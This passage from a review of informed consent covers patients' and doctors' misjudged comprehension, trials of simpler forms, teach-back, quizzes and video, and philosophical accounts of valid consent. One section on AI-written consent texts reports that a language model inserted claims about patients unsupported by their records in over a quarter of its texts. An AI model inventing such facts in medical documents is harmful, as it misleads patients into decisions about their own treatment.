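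Tănase and colleagues conclude that patients often overestimate their understanding, but their data don't show this. The modest correlation between self-ratings and test scores means that confidence is a poor guide to who knows more, which can be true even if patients aren't overconfident on average. Converted to a 0–100 scale, the average self-rating was about 81 and the average test score about 85. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but if anything, this group rated itself a little low.

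The sample was also unusual. The average age was 32, about 71% had a degree, and nobody was ill, frightened or about to have the procedure. The researchers wrote their own quiz and did not check its reliability or difficulty. Most scores were near the top, so the quiz could not distinguish well between people, and that alone may have lowered the correlation. Older, sicker patients would probably score lower on average, and we can't tell from this average how large the gap between felt and tested understanding would be in a hospital.

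People who were willing to sign scored no better than people who refused or said it would depend. If this holds for patients, doctors can't treat willingness to sign as evidence of understanding.

### Can doctors tell who has understood?

The evidence suggests that doctors mostly can't tell which patients haven't understood, so they can rarely make up for patients' poor judgment of their own understanding. In Boston, the staff who obtained consent rated each patient's understanding from 1 to 5. The correlation between their ratings and the patients' test scores was only 0.23, about the same as for the patients' own ratings.

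The anaesthetists in Leipzig did worse, because they believed that nearly all their patients had understood, whether or not they had. They marked all but 19 of the 366 patients as having understood, and 11 of those 19 had made a mistake. If they had explained everything again to only those 19, they would have missed 186 of the 197 patients who had made a mistake.

Doctors are just as confident when asked about their practice in general. *Awareness and practice of patient's rights law in Lithuania* reports a survey in which 96.3% of physicians said they informed patients in a comprehensible way. Of the patients, 82% understood their diagnosis, but fewer than half understood some other topics, such as treatment options and complications.

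Dellson and colleagues found an exception when they gave matching questionnaires to 46 patients and the 17 Swedish doctors who had just told them about a cancer trial. The doctors rated the patients lower than the patients rated themselves on all seven questions. For example, 83% of the patients fully agreed that they had completely understood the spoken information, while the doctors fully agreed for only 57%. The doctors may have been more cautious because they knew researchers would compare the answers, or because they were experienced, with a median of 17 years in cancer care.

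But cautious doctors were no better at telling which patients understood. On each question, the doctor and patient agreed in 47% to 61% of pairs. Given the overall totals, unrelated answers would have agreed in about 48% to 66% of pairs. Neither the doctors' ratings nor the patients' own matched the patients' scores on a 12-question test. The test may be part of the reason, because it covered clinical trials in general rather than the trial on offer, and half of the patients scored 11 or 12. With only 46 pairs, the study could also have missed a weak relation.

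So doctors don't always overestimate how much their patients understand. The more consistent finding is that doctors, whether optimistic or cautious, can't reliably tell which patients have understood.

### Why neither side sees the failure

Suppose two women are about to join the migraine trial. One doesn't know who would pay for her treatment if the tablet injured her liver. She notices this, asks, and gets an answer. The other wrongly believes that her doctor has picked the tablet that suits her. Nothing about this puzzles her, so she asks nothing. Because she nods, has no questions and is happy to sign, the doctor assumes she has understood.

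In the Japanese study, 92% of the women said staff had confirmed their understanding at the end of the explanation, and only 10 of the 376 wanted further information. Yet most of the women were still wrong or unsure about the extra risk. Nobody recorded how the staff checked, but a question like "Is everything clear?" would only have shown whether the women thought they understood. Half of the Romanian volunteers also said they would need no further explanation.

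Hospitals and researchers learn little about the quality of consent by asking people whether they felt well informed, because nearly everyone says yes. In Emanuel and colleagues' trial, about 95% felt well informed, with no significant difference between the forms, although some forms had taught people much more than others.

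## What improves understanding, and by how much?

Since neither patients nor doctors reliably notice a misunderstanding, researchers have tried changing the consent process and testing people afterwards. In 2004 James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed the trials of such changes in medical research, but there were too few to tell whether videos, longer conversations or quizzes improved understanding. Later reviewers had more trials to work with. They cover five main methods:

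- A simpler form has shorter words and sentences, and often tables or pictures.
- In an extended discussion, a doctor or nurse spends more time with the patient, in person or by telephone.
- A video or multimedia presentation explains the trial or operation with narration and animations.
- In teach-back, as described earlier, the doctor corrects the patient's own explanation.
- In a quiz with feedback, the patient answers questions, learns which answers were wrong, and often tries again.

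### How often each method works

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) covers 54 interventions, all from randomised trials about consent to research. A second review covers 60 interventions for consent to surgery and other procedures, from 52 trials published between 2008 and 2018. Both teams counted an intervention as a success if the people who received it scored significantly higher on a comprehension test than the comparison group, which usually went through ordinary consent.

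| Method | Successes, consent to research | Successes, consent to treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler or additional written material | 9 of 22 | 6 of 14 |
| Video, audio and other multimedia | 5 of 16 | 15 of 27 |
| Interactive computer programs | Counted under multimedia | 11 of 13 |
| Extended discussion | 3 of 6 | No separate category |
| Teach-back, or a quiz with feedback | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
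| Other or combined methods | 2 of 7 | 2 of 3 |
| All methods | 20 of 54 | 37 of 60 |

If none of the 60 treatment interventions had any effect, only one or two would have succeeded by chance, so some of these methods work. The success rate was lower in the research trials, perhaps partly because some trials compared a new method with a form that researchers had already simplified.

These counts don't show how much understanding improved, so a trial with a 3-point gain and one with a 23-point gain each count as one success. In an American trial of 575 surgical patients, a computer program prompted doctors to have patients repeat key points before they signed. Those patients averaged 71.4% on a test of their understanding, compared with 68.2% for the others. In a Finnish trial, 100 patients waiting for back surgery took a test, received their corrected answers and discussed them with a nurse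 by telephone. When they arrived for surgery, they averaged 80%, compared with 57% for patients who had only the usual preparation.

The results are least certain for the categories with the fewest trials. All three trials of teach-back or feedback in the treatment review succeeded, but a method that works in only half of trials would still succeed in all three about one time in eight.

The reviewers of the treatment trials rated 23 of the 52 (44%) at high risk of bias and none at low risk. Often more than a tenth of the patients had no test result, or the patients, the staff or the people marking the tests knew who had received the new method, which can affect the marking. However, the methods did about as well in the trials with a lower risk of bias. Interactive programs, for example, succeeded in 6 of 7 trials at moderate risk and 5 of 6 at high risk.

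### How large the improvements are

To combine trials that used different tests, Nishimura and colleagues measured each improvement in standard deviations:

d = (average score with the new method − average score with the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose patients average 60 points after ordinary consent, with a standard deviation of 15. If d is 0.5, the new method raises the average to 67.5, and a typical patient who receives it scores higher than about 69% of the patients who don't.

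| Method | Interventions pooled | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler forms | 11 | 1.73 | 0.99 to 2.47 |
| Extended discussion | 4 | 0.53 or 1.03 | 0.21 to 0.84, or 0.79 to 1.26 |
| Multimedia | 7 | 0.30 | −0.23 to 0.84 |

The review gives two figures for how much extended discussion improves understanding, 0.53 in its abstract and 1.03 in its results section. Either would be a worthwhile improvement.

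The estimated improvement from simpler forms is almost certainly too high for real trials. It implies that the average in the example would rise from 60 to about 86, yet only 9 of the 22 interventions with simpler forms succeeded. Half of the 22 are missing from the pooled average because their researchers did not publish the necessary figures, and only one of the missing studies had a significant result. The improvement was also larger in simulated trials and where no staff were present. In a real trial, staff may already explain what a bad form leaves unclear. One of the pooled studies found that a better document did not increase patients' comprehension.

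Extended discussion worked better in real trials than in simulated ones, and its results varied much less from study to study. But the average includes only four interventions, so one or two more trials could change it considerably.

### Three forms for the same trial

Emanuel, who wrote the 2004 review, and colleagues gave 334 American adults one of three consent forms for the same study. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used the long form in a trial of a stroke-prevention drug with 2,366 participants. To make the medium form, the researchers cut repetition, shortened the sentences, put the risks into tables and added a timeline of clinic visits. They based the short form on a summary template that the US Food and Drug Administration had drafted in 2024.

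The participants came from a panel that represents American adults, with extra people from ethnic minorities and people who had not finished high school. Each person read a randomly assigned form online and imagined being a patient considering joining the study. They then answered 14 comprehension questions from memory, unable to return to earlier pages.

| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
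|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 103 | 107 | 124 |
| Length | 21 pages, 7,080 words | 14 pages, 3,941 words | 3 pages, 1,376 words |
| Estimated reading time | 31 minutes | 18 minutes | 6 minutes |
| American school grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average comprehension score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Right about randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
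| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |

People who read the medium form answered 11.1 of the 14 questions correctly on average, almost two more than people who read the long one. The medium form did significantly better than the long form on five questions and better than the short form on three, and neither beat it on any question. People learned about as much from the short form, which took six minutes to read, as from the long form, which took half an hour, and the difference between their scores could easily be due to chance.

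The short form was as easy to read as the medium form but scored ten points lower. It may have left out details covered by the test, or mentioned them too briefly for people to remember. Testing a form with all the long form's content in the medium form's simple wording would help separate the effects of length and wording.

Judging by the p-value for the medium and short forms, the scores had a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 questions, so the medium form's advantage over the long one was about 0.55 standard deviations. That is about a third of the pooled figure of 1.73, but still a substantial gain from rewriting a document.

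The trial has several weaknesses as a guide to real consent. The volunteers were healthy, so they didn't have the worry or hope of a patient who might need the drug. Nobody discussed the study with them, and the researchers acknowledge that a conversation might remove the differences between the forms. Earlier trials of simpler forms found the largest improvements when the decision was simulated and when no staff were involved. Both were true of this trial, so the gain in a real one is probably smaller. Real participants can also turn back a page, which would probably help readers of the long form most.

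The researchers did not register their hypothesis and analysis before they started, because the journal did not yet require it. Readers therefore can't check whether the researchers chose the main outcome in advance. This probably matters little for the difference in total scores between the medium and long forms, because the evidence for it is strong (p < 0.001). The results for individual questions are less certain, because the researchers compared scores on many questions without adjusting for the number of tests.

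Simpler written material has also helped real patients. In an American trial, 100 people having cataract surgery received the usual explanation, either alone or with a video or one of two information sheets. Those given a sheet written at second-grade level averaged 10.8 out of 12, compared with 7.7 for the usual explanation alone. Those given an eighth-grade sheet averaged 9.1, a gain that could be due to chance.

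Companies that fund trials may worry that clearer forms will put people off. In the comparison of forms, 29.1% of volunteers who read the long form said they would probably join, compared with 18.7% for the medium form and 18.6% for the short one, but these differences were not significant. In real trials, Nishimura and colleagues found that efforts to improve consent left recruitment unchanged or improved it, except in one cancer study that gave doctors a checklist to make sure they disclosed everything. According to Emanuel and colleagues, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have adopted parts of the medium form in their templates.

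### Forms for a single operation

In British hospitals, surgeons often write the risks of an operation by hand on a generic form. A procedure-specific form has those risks already printed on it. Norvill, Bent and colleagues (2024), in *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice*, reviewed 21 studies and found that the printed forms were better records. In one Welsh project, every form in the new system was legible and listed the complications, while only 25% of the generic forms were legible and 62% listed them.

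The evidence that patients understand more is weaker. Four randomised trials tested understanding or recall:

| Operation | Patients | Result with the specific form | Result with the generic form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate surgery | 100 | Better estimate of the chance of another operation | Otherwise no difference |
| Heart bypass | 100 | 82% understood the risks | 10% |
| Hip replacement, published 2021 | 60 | 1.43 risks recalled after four weeks | 0.67 |
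| Hip replacement, published 2022 | 70 | 16% of risks recalled after four weeks | 13% |

The bypass trial found a much larger improvement than the others, so the form probably doesn't explain all of it. The reviewers rated only the 2021 hip trial at low risk of bias. Patients in that trial recalled about twice as many risks with the specific form, but still fewer than two. In the 2022 trial, 30% of patients couldn't recall any risks.

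A better form may also have little influence on what the surgeon says. An American study of 37 patients compared recordings of consultations with forms written specifically for gallbladder and hernia operations. Surgeons discussed 37% of the information on the gallbladder form and 33% on the hernia form. They also raised more than 20 points that weren't on the forms. So a signed form with a full list of risks can be a poor record of what the patient heard.

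### Conversation and teach-back

Unlike a form, a doctor talking with a patient can respond to that patient's mistakes. Extra telephone calls from a nurse improved understanding among people invited to join cancer trials. Group discussions with parents in rural India did not improve understanding, so extra conversation doesn't always help.

In Leipzig, patients who had longer conversations with the anaesthetist understood no more than the others. This may not contradict the trials, because the anaesthetists decided how long to talk and may have spent more time with patients who were struggling, which could have hidden a benefit. Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the extra time. Some of the extra time in Leipzig may also have been spent on topics the researchers didn't test.

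In teach-back, patients repeat what they have been told so that the doctor can find out what they misunderstood. The evidence for it is positive but limited. In an American trial of 99 people having spinal injections, doctors asked one group to repeat 12 key points and did not complete the consent until they had done so without error. These patients averaged 7.4 out of 10 on a test, compared with 5.5 after ordinary consent. A third group looked at diagrams of the same 12 points and averaged 7.3. The benefit may therefore have come from going over the points again, whether or not the patients explained them.

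In the treatment review's three trials of teach-back or feedback, consultations took between 2 and 21 minutes longer on average. Two extra minutes would be easy to justify for a major operation, but 21 would be difficult in a busy clinic unless a nurse could do the extra work or patients could do part of it at home.

### Do quizzes teach people or only correct their answers?

Some computer programs don't let patients continue until they answer correctly. In an American trial, 288 people waiting for a kidney transplant learned about kidneys from donors who carry an increased risk. Half used an app that asked questions between chapters, explained again whatever they got wrong, and opened the next chapter only after a correct answer. The app took 47 minutes on average. These patients scored 67% on a test immediately afterwards, compared with 45% for patients who had only the usual education.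 On a later test, the scores were 58% and 47%.

Part of such a gain may come from memorised answers. Suppose a woman in the migraine trial marks "My doctor chose my tablet" as true and is told she is wrong. Because the question is true/false, she now knows the right answer and will give it next time, even if she has no idea how the tablets were assigned. An inferential question, such as whether the clinic would change her tablet if her headaches got worse, would test her understanding better.

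According to Nishimura and colleagues, most studies of quizzes also retest only the people who fail, so they do not compare two randomly chosen groups. Suppose 100 people take the 12-item true/false quiz described earlier, with its pass mark of 9, and each knows six answers and guesses the rest. About 66 will pass. If the other 34 retake the quiz without any teaching, about 22 of them will pass, raising the pass rate from 66% to 88% although nobody has learned anything.

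The Finnish trial avoided this flaw by randomly assigning patients to receive the corrected test and the telephone call. Six months after surgery, the patients who received them still averaged 75%, compared with 54% for the others. Most people would have forgotten a list of answers long before then, and the conversation with the nurse may have mattered more than the corrected test. The evidence would be stronger if the final test had used new questions.

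Even if patients learn little from a quiz, it can show staff what to explain again. The doctors in Enugu used their test this way before patients signed. If a patient can't name the main risk, her doctor can explain it and then ask what she would do if it happened.

### Video and interactive programs

Some videos clearly improve understanding. In the largest trial in the treatment review, 843 French patients awaiting an examination of their heart arteries received the usual information, and half also watched a five-minute animation. Those who watched it scored 74%, and the others scored 59%. The Taiwanese wound patients averaged about 62 with written information alone and about 73 if they also watched a video. But an American cataract video made no difference, with both groups scoring 79%, and the video in the Toronto study of children and parents made no difference either.

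Written and audiovisual materials improved understanding in 17 of 27 trials when added to the usual explanation, but in only 1 of 8 when they replaced it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from getting the information twice. A Scottish trial of heart surgery patients suggests that the content of the second explanation also matters. Patients who received a tape of their own consultation scored 32 out of 48, compared with 20 for those who received a tape of general information and 14 for those who received no tape.

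Interactive programs let patients choose topics, answer questions or move through the material at their own speed. They improved understanding in both trials that used them in place of ordinary consent, and in 7 of the 9 that added them to it. To control for the effect of extra attention, one Austrian trial gave patients awaiting cataract surgery either an interactive program or a short sham presentation on the same kind of computer. Patients who used the interactive program answered 15 of 19 questions correctly, compared with 12 for those who saw the sham.

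Gains in understanding often fade. American women due to have a hysterectomy improved their test scores by 15% after watching a ten-minute video, compared with 5% for women who had only the usual counselling. The women who watched the video still scored higher on the day of surgery, but six weeks after consent both groups had returned to their starting scores. The fading matters less for an operation, because the women knew more while they could still change their minds. A participant in a two-year trial can leave at any time, so they need to remember for longer and may need the explanation again.

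### Who benefits

The people who most need help may benefit least. A video about research improved understanding among university students, veterans and people with schizophrenia, but the students gained most. In another trial, an interactive computer character that explained a consent form worked better than reading alone, but mainly for people who already had adequate health literacy.

In the trial of three forms, Emanuel and colleagues found no improvement with the medium form among people with less education or people from ethnic minorities. But among people with no more than a high-school education, only 44 read the long form and 36 read the medium one. With groups that small, the researchers could easily have missed an improvement of two correct answers, about what they found overall.

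Only four of the 52 treatment trials examined whether the effect depended on health literacy, and only the kidney transplant app clearly helped people with low literacy. Four trials excluded people who couldn't read well.

### Consent material written by AI

Language models, AI systems that produce text in response to instructions, can rewrite a form in simpler words within seconds and answer a patient's questions at any hour. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research on these uses has examined the text rather than the patient. Of the 33 studies reviewed, 18 assessed answers to patients' questions and 10 assessed consent documents, mainly with readability formulas and doctors' ratings. Only five had people use AI as part of consent, and one of those was a simulation.

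In most of the studies that compared documents, the AI version was easier to read, and the school grade needed to read it was 10% to 47% lower. Forms for one set of orthopaedic operations fell from grade 11.3 to 6.0. Leaflets about four painkillers became harder to read, rising from grade 8.3 to 10.2. Many of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of how accurate current models are.

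A readable form can still explain the risks badly. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean study in which a language model shortened the sentences in consent material for liver surgery. The material became more readable on two measures, but reviewers rated its descriptions of risk lower than those in the original. None of the studies of AI-written surgical documents discussed in the paper showed that patients understood more.

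A hospital in Beijing compared consent texts written by AI and by doctors, using the records of 70 patients who had received targeted drugs for rheumatic disease. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity of large language model–generated versus physician-authored informed-consent*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave the language model DeepSeek-V4-pro each patient's record, without identifying details, and had it write the part of the consent form that covers the treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. Three rheumatologists then rated these texts and those written by the patients' own doctors, without knowing which was which.

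The AI texts had a median score of 60, against 50 for the doctors' texts, and covered risks, benefits and alternatives better. However, 19 of the 70 AI texts (27.1%) contained claims about the patient that her record did not support, while none of the doctors' texts did. The AI texts were also harder to read. The panel that designed the rating scale also wrote the model's instructions, which may have raised the AI texts' scores.

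The invented claims are especially worrying in a consent form. A patient might notice an illness she had never had, but she would be much less likely to notice a false statement that her blood results ruled out an alternative treatment, and she might refuse one that would have suited her. Xie and colleagues recommend that doctors check every item before a patient sees the text, but they didn't measure how long this would take or how many errors doctors would miss.

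Koliou and colleagues also write that the direct evidence on AI-assisted consent is limited to simulations and document analyses. That overlooks some trials with real patients, including two in surgery. Dababneh and colleagues report the results of three randomised trials:

| Procedure | How patients used AI | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Examination of the heart arteries, Turkey | Asked GPT-3 questions, while the other group had consent led by a doctor | Better understanding of the risks, similar satisfaction |
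| Vasectomy, Canada | Talked to ChatGPT before the appointment | Doctors rated their understanding at 8.8, against 6.7, and consultations were about 3 minutes shorter |
| Knee replacement, China | Went through consent with help from ChatGPT | Less anxiety and more satisfaction |

Only the Turkish result is direct evidence that AI improved patients' understanding, and it covers only the risks of one procedure. In the Canadian trial, doctors judged how much the patients had understood, a task that doctors in Boston and Leipzig did poorly. The Canadian doctors may also have known which patients had used ChatGPT. The Chinese patients may have been less anxious because they understood the operation better, or because ChatGPT had reassured them. All three trials raised some concerns about bias, largely because patients know whether they are using AI.

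Satisfaction is an especially poor guide here because it depends on who patients think is talking to them. In a British experiment that Koliou and colleagues describe, people read about a consent conversation and said how satisfied they were. When they believed AI had supported the conversation, 59.5% were satisfied, compared with more than 93% when the researchers attributed the same conversation to a junior doctor or a surgeon.

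## Is consent still valid when understanding is partial?

Even with the best form in Emanuel and colleagues' trial, about a quarter of readers got randomisation wrong. Better materials reduce the number of people who misunderstand a trial, but some will always sign without understanding something important. Philosophers disagree about whether these people have given valid consent. Valid consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise violate the person's rights, such as surgery that would be battery without the patient's agreement. If a participant's consent is invalid, the researcher wrongs her by going ahead, even if the trial never harms her.

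Suppose Elena joins the migraine trial after a researcher has explained everything clearly. She knows she is in a study, could have refused, and can leave at any time. But she thinks her doctor picked the tablet that suits her. Real participants make the same mistake. In interviews for *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals*, one patient had heard that a computer would select the treatment at random, but thought it would choose the more appropriate one based on the patient's condition. A staff member described patients who agreed to join a trial and then asked which treatment the staff would pick for them.

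### Authorising what one doesn't understand

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two meanings of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which someone with substantial understanding, and substantially free from control by others, intentionally authorises a professional to do something. The second is any consent that satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system.

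A person can consent in either sense without consenting in the other. In one of their examples, a 19-year-old thinks carefully and agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where people can't consent to surgery until they are 21. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Conversely, they cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counts as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not.

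One argument for requiring understanding rests on what it means to authorise something. A child who puts up with a spanking from the school principal submits to it but doesn't authorise it. A patient who authorises an operation uses her own authority to permit it and takes on some responsibility for what follows. She can't do that for something she doesn't know about. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Beauchamp and Childress apply the same reasoning to a patient who signs a form without reading it. He may trust his doctor, and so authorise the doctor to proceed, but he hasn't authorised the procedure, because he lacks material information about it, the kind that would matter to a reasonable patient.

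The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the typical standard as requiring a person to fully understand everything the doctor discloses. Beauchamp and his two co-authors require only substantial understanding. People rarely understand even their everyday choices fully, so if a choice deserved respect only when it was fully understood, almost none would. How much understanding is enough depends on what the person is deciding.

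A reasonable patient would surely want to know that she has an even chance of spending six months on a placebo. On this account, Elena has agreed to take part but has not authorised what the researchers are doing. Faden and Beauchamp allow people to hand over decisions, so she could have authorised it without understanding randomisation by telling the researcher to choose her tablet in any way he liked. But she didn't do that; she thought she knew how her tablet was chosen.

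### Is half of all consent to randomised trials invalid?

On average, about half of trial participants understand randomisation. If valid consent requires this understanding, nearly half of consents to randomised trials are invalid. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, points out that if patients and participants must understand what they are told, malpractice is widespread. If no practical reform could ensure comprehension, insisting on it would also prevent valuable treatment and research.

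Few people act as though partial understanding makes consent invalid. In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich (2021) argue that if researchers and ethicists really thought so much consent was invalid, they would stop trials until they could test participants and exclude those who failed. They cite a study in which Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked experts what people must understand before giving samples to a biobank, which stores them for research. The experts agreed on a list of facts, then learned that a third of potential participants had not understood all of them, even after reviewing the information and retaking the test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who had not understood them.

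This reluctance is some evidence that the experts' list was too demanding. But giving samples to a biobank carries little risk, and the experts might have been stricter about a new drug. People can also get used to a practice that wrongs others, so the lack of protest doesn't show that the consents are valid.

Faden and Beauchamp also don't claim that hospitals must discard every consent that isn't an autonomous authorisation. They judge sets of rules by comparing them. Other things being equal, better rules produce more autonomous authorisations, reject fewer of them, and accept fewer consents that aren't autonomous. Faden and Beauchamp see no rational way to set a minimum share of autonomous authorisations, such as 70% or 80%, that rules must produce to be acceptable.

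Suppose 100 people want to join a trial and 60 of them understand it well enough. A clinic that accepts every signature enrols all 100, including the 40 who don't. A clinic that requires a quiz might turn away 5 of the 60 and enrol 10 of the 40. The second clinic enrols fewer people who don't understand but rejects more who do, so the comparison favours neither clinic. A clinic that explained the missed points and let people retake the quiz could do better than both, because more people would understand the trial.

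Faden and Beauchamp accept that rules must also take account of what is fair to ask of doctors and of the effects on patients' welfare and on science. A rule could therefore treat Elena's signature as effective even though she hasn't authorised the trial, but anyone who defends such a rule bears the burden of proof.

### Is a fair chance to understand enough?

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argued in *The Lancet* in 2003 that a participant's consent can be perfectly valid even if she doesn't understand what the researchers have to tell her. In the abstract of a 2007 article with the same title, *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, he says the usual view that consent requires comprehension makes three mistakes. It treats an ethical aspiration as a minimum standard, makes researchers solely responsible for whether participants understand, and would require ending many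 otherwise ethical studies. He thinks anyone who wants to enforce comprehension needs a very good reason, because enforcing it would endanger valuable research.

One possible reason to require understanding is that it lets people protect their own interests. Sreenivasan replies that some trials already protect those interests. An ethics committee has reviewed the trial, it has passed phase I, and its likely benefits to participants outweigh its risks to them, not counting any benefit to science. If joining is in someone's clinical interests, they don't act against those interests by joining without understanding the trial. He suggests that an ignorant decision to join such a trial should count just as much as an ignorant decision to stay out.

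Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, doubts that participants ever have the therapeutic misconception in a trial that is no riskier than ordinary care. A trial of two drugs that doctors already prescribe may look no riskier, but researchers usually need extra blood tests, scans or biopsies, which carry risks and don't help the participant. In the rare trials that need no extra procedures, participants are right to think that the care is for their own good, so in her view they don't have the misconception.

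But people in those rare trials can still misunderstand randomisation. If Elena joined a trial of two established migraine drugs with no extra tests, she could correctly believe that the clinic was trying to treat her well but wrongly believe that her doctor had picked her drug. Sreenivasan's argument may therefore apply to a few trials, but probably not to the large body of research he wanted to defend.

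Bromwich's reply about ignorant refusals is stronger. A woman who refuses an operation out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but leaving her alone doesn't violate her rights. If she agrees out of ignorance, the surgeon cuts into her body without her real permission. People therefore need some understanding of what they are permitting, even when the procedure would benefit them.

*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), by Miller and Wertheimer, makes the standard for valid consent depend on the risks. PRIM&R's *From the director informed consent fair transaction and fond remembrance* describes their two examples, both involving people with depression who wrongly think that a doctor will choose their treatment. In one trial, chance decides which of two standard treatments with similar risks and benefits they get. Miller and Wertheimer think it would be disrespectful and unfair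 to reject people who freely chose to join after a clear explanation, if the trial is a good option for them. In the other trial, which compares an experimental drug with a placebo, the same mistake makes the consent invalid because participants don't realise that they may go without effective treatment.

Under this model, researchers should work harder to check understanding when joining a study could put people at a greater disadvantage. An objection in the PRIM&R post is that, however low the risk, people should always know that they are in research and that its purpose is to produce general knowledge rather than to care for them. Elena knows that she is in a study, but she doesn't fully understand what that means for her treatment.

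### Different standards for telling and understanding

Millum and Bromwich argue that what researchers must disclose and what participants must understand have separate justifications. In their main example, adapted here to the migraine trial, the new tablet can also damage the kidneys, but nobody knows this. The researcher tells a participant about the drowsiness and liver inflammation, and says that there may be unknown risks. The participant understands and agrees, and her consent seems valid. If the researcher knew about the kidney damage but told her only the same things, her consent would seem invalid, even though she would understand exactly as much.

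The difference must come from the researcher's conduct. A researcher who hides a fact that matters to the participant takes illegitimate control of her decision, even if the motive is kind, such as not wanting to worry her. To avoid this, Millum and Bromwich say, researchers must disclose a fact if they know it, have reason to think it relevant to her decision, and judge that she would reasonably expect to hear it. They must also use words she can follow, because explaining a risk in jargon or in a language she doesn't speak can control her decision as much as hiding the risk.

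Millum and Bromwich reject a modified version of the usual view, on which participants must understand every relevant fact that they *could* know. In their example, a participant has an acquaintance who has read an unpublished study of the kidney damage. She could learn about the risk from him, but it is implausible that her consent is invalid because they never discussed it.

Participants need to understand much less than researchers must tell them. A participant has to know that someone is asking for her consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is agreeing to. She doesn't always have to know the purpose, just as a person can lend a friend her car for an hour without knowing why he needs it. But if a patient mishears a request to take blood as a question about traffic and says yes, he hasn't consented to the blood draw. If he does agree to let a nurse draw blood, he has agreed to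 a small sample, and the nurse may not take two pints.

Elena seems to pass this test. She knows she has agreed to take a daily tablet and keep a headache diary, and she knows how to refuse. If the researcher explained randomisation clearly, her consent is probably valid.

The answer depends on how we describe what she agreed to. "Take a tablet from the study" covers a placebo, but "take the drug my doctor chose for me" doesn't. If the way her tablet was chosen is only background, like the friend's reason for borrowing the car, her mistake doesn't affect whether her consent is valid. If the tablet's contents are part of what she permits, she has misunderstood something essential, since a tablet with no drug in it is not what she thought she was taking. Millum and Bromwich say that a person must understand how her consent changes what others may do to her, but people can reasonably disagree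 about whether this includes the tablet's contents.

Their view also doesn't allow researchers to enrol everyone who meets the minimum. In another example, Billy is considering a trial in which surgeons would put an experimental device into his brain. He stares out of the window during the explanation and asks no questions. He may understand enough to consent, since he knows that the surgeons will open his skull, but Millum and Bromwich think it would be wrong to enrol him without checking that he understands the risks. In their view, researchers have a separate duty to help people make good decisions, which becomes more demanding as the stakes rise.

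Clinicians who unknowingly proceed on invalid consent may be blameless, because they had no reason to suspect a mistake. This matters because doctors are poor at telling which patients have understood. But researchers know that long, difficult forms confuse many people. Millum and Bromwich warn that continuing to use methods known to fail, when better ones are available, risks the kind of control that invalidates consent. A research team that keeps a 21-page form when a clearer one exists could therefore be at fault even if it hides nothing.

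### Should the law rely on disclosure at all?

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure fails in medicine as it does in lending and online contracts. Most people don't read the information, many who read it can't use it, and every new disclosure competes for attention with the others. They doubt that simpler wording will help, because the decisions themselves are complicated. People facing an unfamiliar choice often want data less than they want advice from someone they trust.

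The evidence on long and unread consent forms fits this argument. Millum and Bromwich add that the forms resemble the terms and conditions that people accept online after barely looking at them, so readers learn from the format that nobody expects them to engage. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider seem too pessimistic about simplification, since Emanuel and colleagues' medium form clearly improved comprehension. That trial didn't show whether people then made better decisions, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider would want to know.

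Disclosure rules can be useful even when patients learn little from them. If the law lets a researcher keep quiet about a risk, he can steer people into a trial by leaving it out. A duty to disclose makes that harder, and it lets a relative, a journalist or another doctor spot the problem even if the patient doesn't. So the fact that most patients learn little from disclosure isn't a sufficient reason to abolish it, though it is a good reason not to treat a signed form as proof of understanding.

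Gutmann Koch (2024) responds to the same failure with nearly the opposite reform. She would put less weight on technical disclosure and make doctors responsible for ensuring that patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives, partly to reduce inequalities between patients. This could help people with less education, who tend to understand less under ordinary consent. But doctors would have to test patients' understanding, because their impressions of it are unreliable. Doctors who feared liability might also avoid patients who were hard to teach.

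### The same mistake in two trials

Whether Elena's mistake invalidates her consent depends on the account of consent and on the trial. The table compares the placebo trial with one that uses two established migraine drugs and requires no extra tests.

| Account | New tablet against placebo | Two established drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Faden and Beauchamp | Not an autonomous authorisation | Depends on whether it matters to her who chose the drug |
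| Sreenivasan | Probably outside his argument, since half of the participants get no drug | Valid |
| Miller and Wertheimer | Invalid | Valid |
| Millum and Bromwich | Probably valid after a clear explanation, but the researcher should try to correct her | Valid, with less need to correct her |

Ben-Shahar and Schneider aren't in the table because they ask what lawmakers should require, which doesn't settle whether a particular person has consented. Still, their argument suggests that a longer paragraph on randomisation is unlikely to help Elena, but that a doctor's frank advice about whether to join might.

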